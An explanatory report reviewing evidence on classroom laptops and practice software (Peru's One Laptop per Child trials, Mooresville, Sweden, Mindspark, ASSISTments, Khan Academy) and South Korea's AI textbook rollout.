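One-to-one programmes give every student a laptop or tablet, usually for use in lessons and at home. Most of the good studies have found average effects on test scores close to zero, including a large randomised trial in Peru in which researchers tracked results for ten years. The best-known success, in Mooresville, North Carolina, took about four years to become clear and came with new teaching methods. Sweden has moved back towards printed books since 2023, and some American critics now blame laptops for falling national scores.

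### One Laptop per Child

In 2005 a team at MIT's Media Lab announced a "100 dollar laptop" for children in poor countries, but governments ended up paying about $200 for each one. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reports that low-income countries were then spending about $48 a year on each primary pupil, so a laptop cost as much as about four years of schooling. By 2012 the programme, One Laptop per Child, had distributed more than two million laptops in 36 countries, including 902,000 in Peru and 585,000 in Uruguay.

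The laptop was sturdy, used little power and ran free software. The foundation behind it wanted children aged 6 to 12 to own their laptops, and expected them to learn by exploring and working together. The foundation's website gave teachers little guidance on using the laptops in lessons.

Peru's government sent out its first 40,000 laptops in 2008, before anyone had run a large trial of the programme. A careful study of classroom computers in Israel had already found no benefit. The Israeli State Lottery began paying for school computers in 1994. Towns ranked their schools by how well they could use the machines, and the education ministry worked down each list until the town's share ran out. By 1996 the Israeli programme had put 35,000 computers into 905 schools and paid for teacher training.

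In *New Evidence on Classroom Computers and Pupil Learning* (2002), Angrist and Lavy compared schools that had received the computers with schools that had not, including some that had applied unsuccessfully. Elementary teachers with the new computers used them more in lessons, but their pupils did not score higher. Fourth-graders' mathematics scores were lower, by an amount on the border of statistical significance. In a 1999 version of the study, they had called these scores "sharply lower".

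Only about one in six fourth-graders at the schools that applied had the new computers, for an average of about nine months, so the Israeli results are weak evidence of lasting harm. They are better evidence that computers and teacher training do not quickly raise scores. Supporters of One Laptop per Child could fairly reply that most of the Israeli machines were in shared computer rooms, which is very different from a child owning a laptop.

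### The trial in rural Peru

In Peru, Cristia and colleagues worked with the government to randomly choose which small, poor rural schools would get laptops. Of the 319 schools in the trial, 209 were assigned laptops and 110 were not. Most of the laptops arrived around August 2009, and the researchers tested pupils about 15 months later.

By then the chosen schools had 1.18 computers per student and the others had 0.12. In the week before the survey, 82% of students in the chosen schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26% in the others. At home the figures were 42% and 4%.

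None of this measurably raised test scores. The estimated effect on mathematics and language combined was 0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.11 SD. The trial rules out a large gain but not a small one.

Students with laptops did slightly better on three tests of general thinking: completing visual patterns, writing down as many words beginning with P as they could, and matching symbols to numbers at speed. The gains ranged from 0.09 to 0.13 SD, which Cristia and colleagues equate to about five months of normal progress. None of the gains was statistically significant by the usual convention, although the one on the pattern test came very close. In 40% of schools, students had too much time for at least one of the timed tests, but this happened equally often in both groups.

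A 2013 survey of 140 other Peruvian schools repeated the three tests and found no clear gain. The early result may have been luck, or the benefit may have faded.

### Results after ten years

Schools may need years to learn how to use laptops, as Peru's schools seem to have needed with the internet. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) looked for such delayed effects in 531 schools. These schools came from the same original lottery as those in the first trial, but were different schools. Their earlier version, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), gives the fullest account of the results.

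Second-graders took national tests every year from 2009 to 2016, and the laptop schools never pulled ahead. Over the whole period, the study rules out average gains above 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading, a much tighter limit than the first trial's. Students who had been in laptop schools also did no better in eighth grade, with differences of 0.03 SD in mathematics and −0.01 SD in reading.

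There were some signs of harm. The share of primary students who moved up a grade each year was one percentage point lower in the laptop schools than in the others, where it was about 87%. Students were also less likely to finish primary school on time. The 2024 version gave this result some prominence, but with so many outcomes checked, it could be due to chance. A later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), puts the reduction at 2.1 percentage points and says the true effect could be zero. Laptops made no difference to whether students eventually finished school or went to university.

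The comparison weakened from 2011, when the government began sending some laptops to the other schools. By 2019 those schools had 0.4 laptops per student. But the results were the same for the early years, when the gap in laptops was widest.

### Why using laptops did not lead to learning

Researchers in the first trial copied the activity logs from students' laptops. The word processor accounted for 15% of the programs students opened, games for 18% and music programs for 14%. A typical session lasted 40 minutes. Little of the software taught the mathematics or language that the tests covered, and teachers had no clear instructions on which program to use for each lesson.

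Students with laptops did not spend more time on homework or reading. Each laptop came with about 200 books, in communities where only a quarter of families had more than five at home. On average, students said they had read three of them.

About 70% of teachers in the chosen schools had attended a 40-hour training course. The 2013 survey suggests that such training achieved little. Teachers in laptop schools were much more likely to have had it, but their digital skills were no better, and they used computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in other schools, who used them for 3.7 hours. Their students became about 0.4 standard deviations better at operating this particular laptop, but no better at using the internet, which most of them did not have.

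Peru did not fully follow the foundation's plan. Hardly any schools were online, and more than half the students did not take their laptops home. Some head teachers kept the machines at school for safety, although thieves took only 0.3% of them, and some parents feared having to pay for damage. Cristia and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every child had taken a laptop home, on the extreme assumption that only home use matters. They found an effect of 0.01 SD and concluded that a substantial gain was unlikely. That conclusion is too confident, because the margin of error reaches almost 0.3 SD. The long-run results are a better reason to doubt that home use would have helped much, since laptop use at home rose by 20 percentage points in those schools but scores did not rise.

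### Mooresville, North Carolina

Mooresville, a district of about 5,800 students near Charlotte, prepared for a year before giving students laptops. It tested its network, let teachers try the machines and trained them to use the laptops in lessons. The first students received theirs in August 2008, and a year later every student from fourth grade up had one. Many teachers reorganised their lessons so that students watched explanations at home and worked through problems in class.

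*One-To-One Technology and Student Outcomes* (Hull and Duch, 2017) compared Mooresville's scores in grades 4 to 8 with those in neighbouring counties, where no district had a similar programme. The table shows Mooresville's gains relative to those counties since 2008, in standard deviations.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Reading | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

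A gain of 0.17 SD takes an average student to about the 57th percentile. But the published version of the study found no special benefit in the first three years, modest gains from 2012 and a lasting gain only in mathematics, according to The Hechinger Report.

Press coverage made the programme look better than it was. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that 88% of Mooresville's students met the state's standard, up from 73% before the laptops. The figures were correct, but Hull found that scores in neighbouring counties had risen by about the same amount.

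The study's main weakness is that it covers a single district. Anything else that changed in Mooresville after 2008 would look like an effect of the laptops. For example, poverty grew faster in the neighbouring counties in these years, and Hull and Duch could adjust for it only roughly, using the number of students who qualified for subsidised lunches. They found no measurable gains among the poorest students in Mooresville.

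The programme was cheap for what it seems to have achieved. It cost about $1 per student per day, including software and training. The district paid for nearly all of it from its ordinary budget by closing computer labs and buying fewer textbooks and maps.

Hull and Duch also cite a Texas programme in 21 schools where mathematics scores rose by 0.16 SD after two years and 0.20 SD after three, with no change in reading. By contrast, Mora Corral, Escardíbul Ferrà and Di Pietro found in *Computers and students' achievement* (2018) that a laptop programme in Catalonia lowered scores in Catalan, Spanish, English and mathematics by 0.20 to 0.22 standardised points. The Catalan schools were not chosen at random, so some of the gap in scores may reflect other differences between schools.

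### Swedish students from 2008 to 2016

The largest of these studies outside Peru comes from Sweden. Hall, Lundin and Sibbmark (2019), in *Hur påverkas studieprestationer i skolan av en dator per elev?* (How does one computer per student affect school performance?), followed nearly 50,000 students in 161 schools. All of them started seventh grade in a school without a one-to-one programme, so the programme could not have attracted them to the school. About 15% later received a laptop or tablet when their school introduced one. Hall and colleagues compared the change in results at schools that introduced devices with the change at schools that did not.

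On the national tests at the end of ninth grade, the effect was −0.017 SD in mathematics, −0.008 SD in Swedish and −0.005 SD in English. All three are indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error for mathematics runs from a loss of about 0.08 SD to a gain of about 0.04 SD.

The averages may hide a loss among students whose parents had no education beyond upper secondary school. In mathematics, these students fell behind others by a further 0.016 SD for each term with a device, or almost 0.1 SD over the six terms of lower secondary school, though this result is not statistically significant by the usual convention. The evidence is clearer that tablets lowered scores in Swedish, by 0.034 SD per term. That would be 0.2 SD over six terms, but only about 1,100 students in the study had tablets, and students with devices had them for about three terms on average.

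These figures measure the effect of having more technology, since the other schools had computers too. In a 2015 survey, 66% of students in one-to-one schools used a device in most of their Swedish lessons, compared with 28% elsewhere. In mathematics the shares were only 25% and 11%, so a large effect on mathematics would have been surprising.

The results were slightly better for younger children. Hall and Lundin (2023), in *Teaching, technology and test scores*, used a similar method for grades 4 to 6 and again found no important average effect. Scores in Swedish rose a little in schools that had received extra money for their programme, and children of highly educated parents gained in Swedish and English. These gains were all between 0.01 and 0.03 standard deviations per term.

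### What distinguished the programmes that helped

Mooresville seems to have done better because its teachers changed their lessons and had the software and internet access to do so, while Peru's teachers carried on much as before. Teacher training alone does not explain the difference, because Israel and Peru also trained their teachers. Time also mattered, since an evaluation that stopped in 2011 would have found little effect in Mooresville. But ten years were not enough in Peru, where laptops still played only a small part in ordinary teaching.

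The Swedish result on extra money suggests that a laptop programme's effect also depends on how it is funded. A school that pays for laptops out of its existing budget has to give something up, perhaps a teaching assistant, and the measured effect includes that loss. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on comparing programmes that differed in many ways. A district could test them by giving laptops to all its schools and randomly choosing which ones also receive lesson plans and regular coaching for teachers.

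### Sweden's return to printed books

Sweden's government had encouraged the spread of devices. In 2017 it stressed the value of digital tools for every student, partly to make schools more equal, and rewrote official guidelines to require digital skills. By 2018 about three quarters of students in grades 7 to 9 had a computer from their school, up from half in 2015.

In 2022 Sweden's National Agency for Education proposed a new digital strategy intended to give all students the same access and skills. The Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, objected in 2023. Its researchers argued that digital tools impair learning more than they improve it, and that schools should return to printed textbooks and teachers' expertise. Lotta Edholm, then the schools minister, dropped the strategy that May, and the government set aside 685 million kronor for schools to buy books that year.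 Supporters of the change also pointed to an international reading test, on which the average score of Swedish ten-year-olds had fallen from 555 in 2016 to 544 in 2021, a drop of about 0.1 standard deviations.

Neil Selwyn, who studies education technology at Monash University in Australia, accepted that there was no good evidence that technology improves learning. He also thought attacking technology was a convenient way for conservative politicians to signal traditional values.

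Sweden's own studies contradict the hope that laptops would raise results and make schools more equal, but they also show no general harm. The result on tablets and Swedish fits the Karolinska Institute's view best. The fall in reading is weaker evidence for it, because Hall and Lundin found that devices made little difference to Swedish scores in grades 4 to 6, and if anything raised them slightly.

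A 2024 change to the Education Act also strengthened students' access to textbooks, and preschools have not had to use digital tools since 2025. That year the government announced a national ban on mobile phones in compulsory schools, to start in autumn 2026. None of these measures removes laptops from lessons. Schools across the country could claim the book money at the same time, so it will be hard to tell whether the books helped.

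### Laptops and falling American scores

American schools, by contrast, moved toward a device for every student during the pandemic. In a survey of district leaders that Hall and Lundin cite, 42% said their elementary schools had a device for every student when the pandemic began, and 84% said so a year later. The share for middle schools rose from 65% to 90%. The journalist Kelsey Piper notes in *Why schools keep losing the technology bet* (2026) that 88% of public schools now report a one-to-one programme, while students are worse at reading and mathematics than in 2015 and no better than in 2005.

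Both trends are real, but many other things changed over the same years. Schools closed in 2020, and absences rose afterwards. Teenagers spent more time on their own phones, which would affect them even in a school with no laptops. Congress replaced the No Child Left Behind Act in 2015, which eased the pressure on schools with low scores.

It is unclear from the timing whether laptops lowered test scores. On the main national test, average eighth-grade mathematics scores were the same in 2019 as in 2015, although many middle schools already had laptops by then. Scores fell by 8 points, or about 0.2 SD, between 2019 and 2022, but schools closed and rushed to buy devices during the same period. Reading scores had begun to slip before the pandemic, so closures cannot explain the start of that decline, though phones or laptops might.

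The research on laptops gives a rough idea of how much they could have contributed to the fall in eighth-grade mathematics scores. If laptops lowered scores in the United States by about 0.08 SD, the harmful end of the Swedish study's margin of error, they would account for less than half of the fall. If the effect were as large as the Catalan estimate, they could account for all of it. American students have had their devices for longer than the students in the Swedish study, so neither figure applies directly to the United States.

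Better evidence would require a record of when each district introduced its devices. Researchers could then check whether scores fell earlier in districts that bought laptops in 2014 than in similar districts that waited until 2020, and whether they fell more among students who used the laptops more in class. Districts that now want to cut back could provide a better test by removing laptops from a randomly chosen half of their schools first. Students in both halves would have the same phones at home and would have lived through the same school closures.

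## Practice and tutoring software before generative AI

Practice software sets exercises, checks the answers and usually gives hints, and tutoring software also explains the material. Developers write these products to teach what school tests cover, whereas Peru's laptops held little that taught mathematics or language. In 2004 the US Education Department began a large randomised trial of products already on sale, which found no significant effect on test scores. Later trials in India and Maine found clear gains, mostly where teachers or other staff made sure students used the software. Most students use the software much less than its makers recommend, and large studies of ordinary use in the United States have found gains of only about 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations.

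### The national trial

Congress ordered the trial in the No Child Left Behind Act, when districts were already spending heavily on software. In September 2003 the Education Department invited developers to submit products and received 160 submissions. Researchers rated them on earlier evidence that they worked, whether they could run in many schools at once, and whether the company could train teachers. Two expert panels made recommendations, and the Department chose 16 products, 15 of which appear in the results. Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues (2007), in *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*, acknowledge that this selection favoured the software, since every product had some evidence behind it.

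The trial took place in 132 schools in 33 districts. Most were poorer than average, and none already used similar products. The 439 teachers had all volunteered, and researchers randomly chose which of them in each school would get the software. Its makers trained those teachers, while the others taught as usual, sometimes with different software. Students took standardised tests in autumn 2004 and spring 2005.

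The table shows the spring results. Algebra scores are percentages of correct answers. The other scores use a scale with a national average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 21 points.

| | Products | Yearly use per student | Licence per student | Score with software | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, first grade | 5 | 30 hours | $100 | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Reading, fourth grade | 4 | 7 and 20 hours (two products) | $96 | 42.1 | 41.7 |
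| Mathematics, sixth grade | 3 | 17 hours | $18 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Algebra | 3 | 15 hours | $15 | 37.3% | 38.1% |

The reading differences were 0.02 or 0.03 SD, and the sixth-grade difference was about 0.07 SD. Algebra students with the software did slightly worse. None of these differences was statistically significant. Nearly all the teachers still said they would use the products again, so teacher satisfaction is weak evidence that students are learning more.

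### The makers' objections

The software industry disputed the findings at once. Trotter (2007) reports in *Major Study on Software Stirs Debate* that a trade group blamed poor implementation, and that Margaret Honey, a researcher who had advised on the study's design, was baffled that anyone expected a large effect from so little use. Students had spent only about 10% of their reading or mathematics time on the software. Mark Dynarski, who led the trial, replied that teachers had received training and support, and that the 10% figure reflected their professional judgement.

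Both points are reasonable. The trial measured what a district gets when it buys a product and trains its teachers, which it needs to know before it pays, but not what the software could do with more use. Critics quoted in THE Journal's *DOE Software Study* (2007) also said the Department had overlooked teachers' professional development, though at least 94% of teachers at every grade level had attended the software makers' training.

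Another complaint was that the trial averaged the results of good and bad products. In a letter to Education Week (2007), a technology executive called it ridiculous to include Cognitive Tutor, an algebra program with more than ten years of favourable research, alongside weaker programs. Companies also complained that the Department had not published a result for each product, although they had volunteered on the understanding that it would report only on groups of products.

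The second report, *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009), did give separate results for ten products. Students with Cognitive Tutor scored 1.3 percentage points lower than those without it, but the difference was not significant. Only LeapTrack, a fourth-grade reading program, produced a significant gain, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. With ten products tested, that one gain may be due to chance, as the Grade 4 result on calculators may have been.

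The trial was large enough to judge software in general but too small to judge most individual products, so these results don't show that the other nine were useless. Destination Reading, a first-grade program, had almost the same estimated gain as LeapTrack (1.91 points against 1.97), but its margin of error ran from a loss of 0.07 SD to a gain of 0.26 SD.

Campuzano and colleagues studied the 115 teachers who stayed for a second year to check whether teachers needed more than a year to learn to use the software well. Results improved significantly in algebra, worsened significantly in sixth-grade mathematics and did not change significantly in reading, so experience alone did not reliably improve them.

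The two years of research cost $14.4 million, according to *Reading, Math Software Found to Have Little Effect on Scores* (Viadero, 2009). Dynarski told Viadero that the results would not dissuade a school that already had the computers and wanted one of the products, but that a sceptical school with little money could take them as support for its doubts. Before the first results came out, Congress had already cut its main fund for school technology from $700 million a year to $272 million. Government Executive's *Missing the Mark* (2007) attributes the cuts to tighter budgets and growing doubts about the software.

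In 2008 the National Mathematics Advisory Panel viewed software more favourably than calculators. It found that studies of mathematics software had generally shown positive effects, especially for drill and tutorials, but that results varied widely and the national trial had found no positive effects under typical conditions. The Panel concluded that the research did not yet show what makes software effective in ordinary schools. Later trials partly explain this.

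### Mindspark in India

Mindspark is an Indian program that teaches mathematics and Hindi. It tests what each student knows, then sets work at that level regardless of grade. In a trial published in 2019, Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian offered it to 314 students at after-school centres. After four and a half months, they were 0.37 SD ahead of the comparison group in mathematics and 0.23 SD ahead in Hindi.

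Gains of that size are rare, but the students had volunteered, the centres existed to run the program, and the lessons came on top of ordinary schooling. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, therefore tested the program inside government schools in Rajasthan. They randomly chose 40 of 80 schools, which replaced a quarter to half of their mathematics and Hindi lessons with sessions in a computer room. Each of these schools had a locally hired assistant to look after the computers, and students shared machines when there were too few.

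After 18 months, students in these schools were ahead by 0.22 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.20 in Hindi. Because the software replaced lessons, longer school hours cannot explain the gain. Most other attempts to replace lessons with software have done worse. Muralidharan and Singh cite an earlier Indian program that lowered scores and a large Brazilian trial of Khan Academy, a free website with lessons and exercises, that found no significant effect.

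Mindspark's success probably depended on how far behind the students were. The average eighth-grader in the study was working at a fourth-grade level in mathematics, and classmates ranged from second-grade to eighth-grade level. Most students in such a class cannot follow lessons from the eighth-grade textbook, while the software can give one student subtraction and another equations. This helps less in a class where most students are close to grade level.

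The students did no better on their schools' own exams. Those exams tested grade-level material, so a student who had progressed from third-grade to fifth-grade mathematics could still fail an eighth-grade exam. The researchers' test included easier questions, so it could detect such progress. A ministry that looked only at exam results would have concluded that the program had failed.

### ASSISTments in Maine and North Carolina

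ASSISTments is a free American website for mathematics homework. It relies more on feedback than on matching work to each student. Suppose a class has to add 1/2 and 1/3. A student who types 2/5 learns at once that the answer is wrong, may get a hint, and can try again. Before the next lesson, the teacher opens a report that shows how many students got each problem right and which wrong answers were common. If half the class typed 2/5, the teacher can explain why adding the tops and bottoms of fractions doesn't work, and skip the problems that everyone solved.

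Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, tested the homework site ASSISTments in Maine, where every seventh-grader already had a laptop. Their analysis covers 2,850 students in 43 schools. The researchers had paired nearly all of these schools by size and earlier results before randomly choosing which would use the site. Teachers in the chosen schools had three days of training and regular visits from a coach, and they practised with the site for a year before the year used to measure its effect. The other schools set homework in their usual way.

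At the end of the year, students in the ASSISTments schools scored 0.18 SD higher on a standardised test that they took without using the site. The difference was 0.29 SD for students who had started in the lower half and 0.12 SD for the rest.

Students had used the site for only 14 hours on average, slightly less than students in the national trial used their mathematics products. Honey's objection about time therefore can't fully explain why the national trial found so little. In Maine the homework came largely from textbooks that schools already used, so the main differences were the immediate feedback, the reports and the coaching. The Maine trial could not separate their effects. An earlier experiment with 63 students gives some support for immediate feedback, though it lasted two days. Students who got immediate feedback from the computer scored higher than those who waited until the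 next day for the teacher's corrections.

A second trial, in 63 North Carolina schools, used the same design: a practice year, then a year that counted toward the results. Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement* reports that the pandemic closed the schools during the second year. Researchers could not test the students at the end of seventh grade, so they used the state test a year later. Arnold Ventures' *A Replication Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of ASSISTments* puts the gain at about 31% of a year's normal progress, or roughly 0.1 SD.

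A gain that lasts a year after students stop using a product is encouraging, because many effects in education fade. But the *Evidence Summary for ASSISTments* (2024) reports that the trial began with 9,073 students, and WestEd, the research organisation that ran it, had eighth-grade results for only about 6,000. If the missing students differed between the two groups of schools, the estimate could be too high or too low.

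Coaches who visit classrooms are hard to supply nationwide, so the next study, *Scaling Teachers’ Professional Development for ASSISTments* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025), replaced them with online training and meetings. It found an average gain of 0.04 SD, which was not statistically significant, and a significant gain of 0.10 SD among students who had started below the 50th percentile. In more than a third of the classes, too few students finished their assigned problems to meet the researchers' standard.

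The three results, 0.18, 0.1 and 0.04 SD, suggest that the benefit shrinks as teachers get less support, but other things changed too. The latest study began as a randomised trial and ended as a comparison with 2,855 matched students, who may have been using other practice software by then. Mingyu Feng worked on all three studies, so a trial by an unconnected team would be useful.

### Recommended and typical use

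Software makers usually recommend a minimum amount of practice, and most students do less. Khan Academy recommends 30 minutes a week, but average use was 10 to 15 minutes in a study of about 200,000 American students, according to *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, a summary by Yamkovenko, Khan Academy's head of efficacy research. Laurence Holt, who has worked in educational software, argued in the journal *Education Next* in 2024 that only about 5% of students use online mathematics programs as much as the makers recommend, and that the makers' best results come from this group.

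Schools may not know how little their students practise. In the national trial, sixth-grade teachers reported about 51 hours of use over the year, while the software's records showed 17 hours for the average student. Teachers may have counted every scheduled hour, including time when a student was absent, sharing a machine or not logged in.

Results for the 5% are weak evidence of what a product does, because those students were probably different to begin with. Suppose a school gives 1,000 students a program that has no effect. 100 of them are keen and would improve by 14 points over the year anyway, and the other 900 would improve by 8. Only 50 students use the program for thirty minutes a week, and 45 of them are keen.

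| | Students | Keen students | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the program as recommended | 50 | 45 | 13.4 points |
| Used it less or not at all | 950 | 55 | 8.3 points |
| Whole school | 1,000 | 100 | 8.6 points |

The maker can truthfully advertise that students who used the program as recommended improved by 60% more than other students, even though a similar school without the program would also have improved by 8.6 points. Adjusting for the previous year's scores would not remove the bias if keen students started the year with the same scores as everyone else and then worked harder.

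A program can also help its heavy users without raising a school's average score much. If it raised the scores of those 50 students by 0.2 SD and did nothing for the other 950, the school's average would rise by 0.01 SD. A district that pays for 1,000 licences should therefore ask for the result across all 1,000 students.

### Khan Academy and i-Ready in ordinary classes

The study that Yamkovenko describes, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), was designed to deal with this bias. Khan Academy worked on it with researchers from Stanford and the University of Toronto. For each student, the team used the average practice of the rest of the class (the other 29 students in a class of 30), so that a keen student's own habits would not count. They followed the same students and teachers over three years and checked whether mathematics scores were higher in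 years when the class used Khan Academy more.

A teacher could still have made some other improvement in the same year they started using the site more. The researchers found that extra mathematics practice was not associated with higher reading scores, which makes a general improvement in teaching a less likely explanation but does not rule out a new mathematics textbook. The study is good evidence by the standards of this field, though it is weaker than a randomised trial, and Khan Academy had an interest in the result.

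Yamkovenko calls the effect significant but gives no figure. Piper puts the gain from typical use at 0.03 SD. She quotes Reich, who asks what anyone can expect from other products if this is the result of 20 years and more than $100 million of development. But typical use is 10 to 15 minutes a week, or six to nine hours in a school year, and few things a school can do in that time have a large effect. If gains grew in proportion to practice, 30 minutes a week would bring a respectable 0.06 to 0.09 SD, but the study of typical use can't show whether they do.

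A similar figure comes from a study of i-Ready, which tests students in reading and mathematics and then assigns lessons. *Evaluating a Personalized Online Learning Tool for Academic Recovery* (Darling-Aduana and Capers, 2026) examined a district in the south-eastern United States that introduced i-Ready after the pandemic. Students who used it scored 0.04 to 0.05 SD higher in mathematics and 0.03 to 0.04 SD higher in reading than similar students who did not. The study was independent, whereas earlier favourable ratings of i-Ready had relied on research by or for the company that sells it.

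Only 41% of students whose school and grade had access to i-Ready used it, and some teachers seem to have chosen which students used it. Darling-Aduana and Capers adjusted for earlier scores and family background, but they could not account for other help these students may have received. They describe their results as associations rather than effects.

They also write that such tools seem to work best at 40 to 100 hours a year. Most of the district's students did far less. Users completed about 20 mathematics lessons of 25 minutes, or a little over eight hours. Forty hours of mathematics would take about 96 lessons, and at most 1% of the students had more than 100 assigned to them. A school that set everyone 40 hours would be relying on the results of a few unusual students, and would have to take the time from something else.

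### Staff who make sure students practise

A trial in India directly tested whether more use leads to more learning. The state of Uttar Pradesh had introduced Khan Academy in 105 government boarding schools in 2022, with training and technical support for teachers. Only 44% of the 27,309 registered students logged in during the school year. Internet and power cuts were common, registering students took a long time, and nobody in the schools was responsible for the program.

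J-PAL's *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes* summarises an experiment that randomly assigned a dedicated staff member to 28 of 83 schools. These staff members scheduled two Khan Academy sessions a week, kept students on task, dealt with faults and chose exercises to match the lessons. The other 55 schools had the same software and initial training. Over 31 weeks, students averaged 47.4 minutes of practice a week in the schools with the extra staff member and 7.2 minutes in the others.

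Students in the schools with extra staff finished 0.44 standard deviations ahead in mathematics, at a cost of about $14 per student. This comparison avoids the bias in results for heavy users because the extra staff were assigned to schools at random and the researchers counted all the schools' students, motivated or not.

The software's share of the gain is harder to determine. Each student got about 21 extra hours of mathematics practice, some of it outside school hours, and the same hours spent on good worksheets with an adult supervising might also have raised scores. The staff also gave out medals and earphones for regular practice. To separate these effects, a trial would need a third group of schools with the same staff, hours and rewards but exercises on paper.

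Schools in Rajasthan provide some evidence of what happens when such support is reduced. After the main Mindspark trial, the program cut costs by sharing one assistant among three or four schools. Students then spent less time on the software and their gains shrank, although the gain per hour of use did not. Muralidharan and Singh suggest that governments monitor hours of use as the program spreads, since the software records them automatically and tests are slow and expensive. This measure is useful as long as nobody is rewarded for it, because a head teacher could meet a target of 40 minutes a week by leaving students logged in.

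## South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea planned to introduce practice software, which the government called AI digital textbooks, in every school at once. The textbooks reached classrooms in March 2025. About a third of schools took part, and most of their students never logged in. That August, after one semester, the National Assembly removed the software's status as textbooks. Nobody seems to have measured whether students learned more with it.

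### The 2023 plan

Lee Ju-ho, the education minister under President Yoon Suk Yeol, announced the programme in June 2023. He hoped to make education more equal and reduce families' heavy reliance on private tutoring, as Park and Cho (2023) report in *Minister turns to AI classes to cool competition in education*. Edunet's *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안* (2023), the ministry's published plan, describes teachers who want to teach each child individually but have dozens in a class and end up teaching to the average. Software would assess what each student knew and set suitable exercises, leaving teachers more time for discussions, projects and emotional support.

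The ministry required every textbook to include diagnostic tests, recommended work for each student and an "AI tutor". Teachers would get help planning lessons, and students, parents and teachers would see results on a dashboard. On a sample screen in the plan, a third-grader gets 92% of simple additions right but only 55% of two-digit subtractions. The screen also shows a prediction that the subtraction score will rise to 80% once the child understands borrowing.

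These functions are mostly adaptive practice, the approach that Mindspark uses in India. The plan also lists generative AI, virtual reality and the metaverse among the technologies to include, but publishers could provide all the required functions without generative AI. At a demonstration in December 2024, the makers of an English textbook showed how shy children could record themselves speaking and how teachers could follow pupils' writing in real time (Asia Economy's *First Physical Reveal of AI Digital Textbook*). Trials of practice software are therefore a better guide than trials of chatbots to what these textbooks might have achieved.

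The first textbooks covered mathematics, English and computing, for grades 3, 4 and 7 and the first year of high school. The ministry wanted to add Korean, social studies, science and home economics by 2028. It left out the first two grades, and subjects such as music, art and physical education.

### Public and private costs

The government spent 1.41 trillion won, about $1 billion, on preparations between 2023 and 2025, according to Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal*. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) reports $760 million over three years for training teachers to use digital technology, which probably overlaps with that total. Publishers put their own investment at 800 billion won, though they have an interest in a high figure because they are now suing for their losses.

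Subscriptions would have cost more than the preparations. State auditors cited estimates that the annual cost would rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion in 2028, for a total of 2.8 trillion over the four years. The National Assembly's research service had estimated the total for the same years at between 1.93 trillion and 6.62 trillion won. Regional education offices were supposed to pay out of their general grants, but the auditors found that the ministry had not consulted them first.

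### What the ministry knew before the launch

The ministry's plan offers little evidence that the textbooks would work. It cites the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who argued in 1984 that one-to-one teaching is the most effective kind, but he was writing about human teachers. It also cites a 2020 assessment in which KERIS, a state agency for education technology, credited earlier digital textbooks with improving problem solving, collaboration and motivation. Those textbooks gave every student the same content, so the assessment is weak evidence about software that adapts to each student.

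In 2022, only 13% of primary students in grades 3 to 6, 15% of middle school students and 9% of high school students opened the earlier textbooks. The ministry thought this was partly because the textbooks differed too little from the printed books.

The ministry had tried the earlier textbooks in 296 schools between 2014 and 2017 before offering them more widely. The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, found that it ran no such pilot for the AI textbooks. According to Asia Economy's *Board of Audit and Inspection*, officials settled on the 2025 launch in seven internal meetings. They later held 22 forums, workshops and other meetings, but never asked students, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the textbooks, or whether to make them compulsory. Publishers received key technical standards about three months after the ministry had invited submissions, and had to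 redesign their systems.

Schools got a short trial of the textbooks just before the launch. The ministry changed the trial dates three times because textbook selection and fee negotiations were running late (Asia Economy's *AI Textbook Pilot Operation Date Changed Three Times*). The final trial period lasted less than two weeks, which was enough time to check that the software worked but too little to tell whether students learned from it.

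Although the ministry had not run a pilot, it was reasonable to hope that good software would help, because trials of Mindspark's after-school centres and of ASSISTments had already found clear gains. The ministry wrote in its plan that it wanted to avoid repeating the failed optimism that had greeted earlier technologies. It planned studies lasting one, three, five and ten years, and wanted 880 teachers to monitor the textbooks in use, but all of this was to happen after the launch. If every school had started at once, as planned, researchers would have had no schools without the textbooks for comparison.

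### From compulsory to voluntary use

In May and June 2024, 56,505 people signed a parents' petition against the textbooks. They were worried about screen time and wanted scientific studies of children's wider development as well as their learning, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. The Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union later surveyed 2,626 teachers and reported that they were poorly prepared. The union was critical of the programme, so teachers who shared its view may have been more likely to answer.

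In October 2024, Lee said the 2025 launch could not change because the ministry would settle the list of publishers by the end of November (Asia Economy's *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal"*). He was more flexible about later years. When the ministry certified 76 textbooks that November, it also dropped Korean and home economics from the programme and delayed social studies and science until 2027.

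Legislators wanted more than that, and on December 26 the National Assembly passed a bill to make the textbooks "educational materials", which schools could ignore (Asia Economy's *National Assembly Downgrades AI Textbooks to 'Educational Materials'... Education Act Amendment Passed*). The Assembly had already impeached President Yoon after he declared martial law three weeks earlier, so the bill went to the acting president, who vetoed it, according to Breeze in Busan's *South Korea Reverses AI Textbook Policy After Public and Legal Pushback* (2025).

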